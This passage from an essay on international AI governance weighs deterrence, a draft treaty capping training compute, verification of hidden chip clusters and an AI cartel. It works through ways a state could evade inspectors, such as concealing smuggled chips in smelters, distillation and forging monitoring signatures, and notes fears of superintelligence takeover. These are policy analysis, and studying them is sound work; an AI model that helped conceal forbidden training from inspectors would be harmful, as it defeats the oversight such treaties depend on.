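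James Fearon, in the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, questions whether they would need to. He argues that even a far more advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear force in a first strike, because the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks, and the attacker could never test the whole plan. If he is right, a state that came second in AI could still deter an invasion, and it would not be worth risking nuclear war to avoid second place. Karl Mueller adds that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, even if their fears have no technical basis.

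MAIM is more convincing as a warning about what frightened governments might do than as a way to keep them calm. Its safest parts are regular talks about red lines, transparency and inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage will push states to accept these. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Mazarr proposes going straight to mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war.

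### A treaty against large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Members of its governance team, including MAIM's critic David Abecassis, drafted a treaty to stop that, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They expect its ban on building superintelligence to last until researchers can make it safe, possibly for decades.

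| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with exceptions for uses judged safe, such as self-driving cars |
| Further training of an older model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times what the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the state of the art because nobody can predict what a larger model will be able to do, and because better methods will get more out of the same compute. People could still run existing models, including the 50 to 100 that, by mid-2025, had already been trained with more compute than the limit.

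The treaty measures computing power in H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used to train AI. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared site. Governments would have 120 days to register these chips by type, serial number and location, and would update the list every 90 days. Moving registered chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre and certify the destruction of broken ones.

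Limiting compute alone wouldn't stop progress, so the treaty also restricts research. It bans work that would make general AI systems much more capable or cheaper to train. It also bans better AI chips and methods for spreading a training run across many small sites. Medical and other specialised research could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them.

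They cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which automatically made information about nuclear weapons secret in the United States. The Act is a limited precedent for AI because governments produced most nuclear weapons research in secret, while much of AI's know-how is already public, including DeepSeek's training method. The US Supreme Court has also never decided whether the government can automatically treat privately created nuclear information as secret.

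A council of only the United States and China at first would run the treaty. It could order an inspection of a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any country. Twenty-four hours is too short to remove thousands of chips unnoticed, especially since officials could search vehicles leaving the site. But every inspection needs the council's unanimous consent, so either country could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. A veto would give the other country grounds for suspicion, but less information than an inspection would.

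If a state appears to be building superintelligence, the other members would normally begin with sanctions. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and under the draft everyone else is asked not to treat this as aggression. The treaty therefore ultimately relies on the same threat as MAIM. Its red line is clearer, because a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is more precise than "fully autonomous research". It also gives an accused state a chance to explain itself before anyone attacks, but bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be just as dangerous under the treaty.

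A state could leave the agreement after 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or destroy its large groups of chips and the machines to make more. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and the United States or China would be much harder to punish.

### Finding 3,200 hidden chips

Suppose a government secretly wants to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the treaty's limit, in 90 days. There are 7.776 million seconds in 90 days, so it needs about 1.29 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, the number of chips is

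10²⁵ / (7,776,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3,200.

At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, the chips would cost about $100 million, which any major government could afford. Each H100 draws 700 watts. The table shows how the task changes with the size and length of the run.

| Secret run | Chips needed | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | 32,000 | 22.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days | 3,200 | 2.3 megawatts |
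| 10²⁵ FLOP in one year | 800 | 0.6 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days | 320 | 0.2 megawatts |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but they aren't sure about one with 1,000. A site with 3,200 falls between the two, so detection is plausible but far from certain. They also assume that a chip using less precise arithmetic can do about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, in which case the 90-day run needs only about 1,300 chips, and a cheater who trained for longer could use even fewer.

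No single method would be enough to check another country's compliance. Scher and colleagues rate how useful each would be, but these ratings are their own judgments, since nobody has tried such a system.

| Method | Site with 10,000 chips | Site with 1,000 chips | Site with 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Little use |
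| Power use | Very useful | Little use | Little use |
| On-site inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Tracking through chip software | Little use | Little use | Somewhat useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

Inspectors could use sales records to trace new chips fairly reliably, because so few companies can make advanced ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them, although China is building its own supply chain. Old chips are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A secret site with 3,200 chips would need only about 3% of the lower figure.

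Satellites can detect large buildings, power lines and waste heat. Including cooling and other equipment, the site might use 4 or 5 megawatts, roughly as much as a large hospital. It would be easy to miss inside an aluminium smelter, which can use a hundred times as much. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to all the smelters.

An inspector inside a building can immediately recognise a data centre, but it is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Operators would declare each job, and inspectors would rerun a random sample to check the results. If 5% of the declared jobs were false, 100 random checks would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one. Inspectors could also require slow connections between the chips, which are usually fast enough to run a model but not to train one.

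This works only at declared sites, and even there some governments would resist. The treaty allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive military and intelligence sites and relies more on automated checks there, but a government could also hide a forbidden run most easily at those sites.

Devices built into chips could one day report how people use the chips, without an on-site inspector. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop devices that a capable state would struggle to defeat. Until then, owners could refuse to install tracking software on their existing chips.

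Whistleblowers can reveal secret projects that cameras miss, because such projects need researchers, technicians and suppliers. The treaty offers asylum to anyone who reports one. But people in the United States would probably find it easier to speak out than people in China, so American officials might worry that their country was revealing more than it learned.

Several weak detection methods can be quite strong together. If five methods each had a 30% chance of finding the site and worked independently, at least one would succeed 83% of the time. The real chance would be lower because the methods aren't independent. A government that put smuggled chips inside a smelter would defeat the sales records, satellites and power readings at once.

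A higher limit would be easier to verify. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because states couldn't reliably detect them. Governments could likewise begin by banning only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, which would need about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days. Scher and colleagues consider declaring the largest sites first. But a higher limit would allow models much more capable than those they want to ban, so governments would have to decide how much extra danger to accept in return for more confidence that nobody was cheating.

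### A cartel instead of a ban

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that a treaty like this could work. They argue that arms control is difficult when a technology's civilian and military uses look the same and are closely connected. Inspectors can't check the military uses without learning other military and commercial secrets. They call this situation a "dead zone" and place AI in it.

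They propose a less strict arrangement with no limit on training, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance through separate hardware, verifiable watermarks or special safety rules. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, because governments could pay more for systems that met the standards and shut other suppliers out of their markets.

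This would reduce one cause of the security dilemma, because each country could more easily tell the other's civilian data centres from its military ones. Neither country would have to stop developing AI, so the cartel would be much easier to accept than the treaty. American companies might still need protection from antitrust suits, as with a joint slowdown.

But a government planning a surprise would have no reason to label its systems honestly, and it could copy a civilian model onto unmarked computers. The cartel also does little about an accident with a civilian model or a company's attempt to automate AI research. The plan is reasonable for people who mainly fear misunderstandings between armies, but it offers almost nothing to those who fear superintelligence itself.

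The treaty, by contrast, would make both countries stop at the same level. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that America would give up its lead and that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

### What better mathematics does to a compute limit

A limit on training compute works best if more capable models always need more compute. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three every year. The table applies that rate to the 3,200-chip run, with the same chips and the same 90 days.

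| Years of progress | Chips needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 360 |
| 3 | 120 |
| 5 | 13 |

Because the compute needed for the run falls by two-thirds every year, after five years it would fit on fewer than the 16 chips that anyone could keep without declaring them. A compute limit without a research ban would therefore be temporary. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall like this.

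Models that are good at mathematics could make it even more temporary. Designing a better training method is partly a mathematical problem, and a program can often check quickly whether a new method works better on a small model. If AI doubled the speed of progress, the five years in the table would become two and a half.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, would let an international agency lower its compute limit as methods improve. The institute's draft similarly lets the head of its technical body change a limit for 30 days in an emergency unless the United States or China objects. These rules help only if the agency knows about the improvement, which may be a few pages of mathematics on one researcher's computer.

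Distillation is especially hard to catch. Suppose someone trains a model with 32 billion parameters on 800,000 answers from a stronger model, each 5,000 tokens long. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass needs about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the level at which the treaty requires approval, and 16 chips could do it in about a day and a half.

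The treaty's lower limit for older models would catch some larger efforts. The treaty's figures for V3 and R1, both rounded, suggest that R1's later training took very roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times the limit. But training by trial and error is harder to recognise than ordinary training. As R1's method shows, the model spends much of its time writing answers, which looks like normal use. Developers might be able to generate the answers at many separate sites and send only the results to the place where they update the model, which would make slow connections between chips a weaker safeguard.

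### What better mathematics and planning hide

Running a trained model for longer doesn't count as training. When OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the main evidence was a proof on the company's computers, and outsiders learned of it because OpenAI announced it. If the agents had instead found a way to break a foreign cipher, OpenAI or the US government could have kept it secret, and satellite images of the data centre would have looked the same.

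A military plan is just as easy to hide. Inspectors might know that a model is running on declared chips but not whether it is arranging deliveries or planning an invasion. A training limit or a threat to bomb large data centres does little to stop an existing model from producing a dangerous plan.

Better mathematics could also weaken or strengthen verification. Cameras and chips that send reports to inspectors need digital signatures to prevent forgery. Claude's attack on the proposed signature scheme HAWK shows that AI can find weaknesses in such systems. If one government secretly found a flaw in the signatures used for inspections, it could send false reports that looked genuine. But formal proofs could help engineers show that a monitoring device behaves as intended, and the two governments could require several signature schemes based on different mathematics.

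If better methods let a state improve AI with a few hundred hidden chips instead of a huge data centre, its rivals would have much less to find or attack. A state trying to outrun every rival would still want as many chips as possible, so the largest sites would remain vulnerable. MAIM might therefore be of some use against an open bid for dominance but do little about a sudden mathematical discovery.

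Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty when it wasn't obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that if models with that ability were trained, governments would have to control their use as well as their training. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such models now exist. A limit on new training negotiated now would leave those models in use. Inspectors would also need to check what the models were working on, and neither country is likely to show a rival the work of its codebreakers and war planners.
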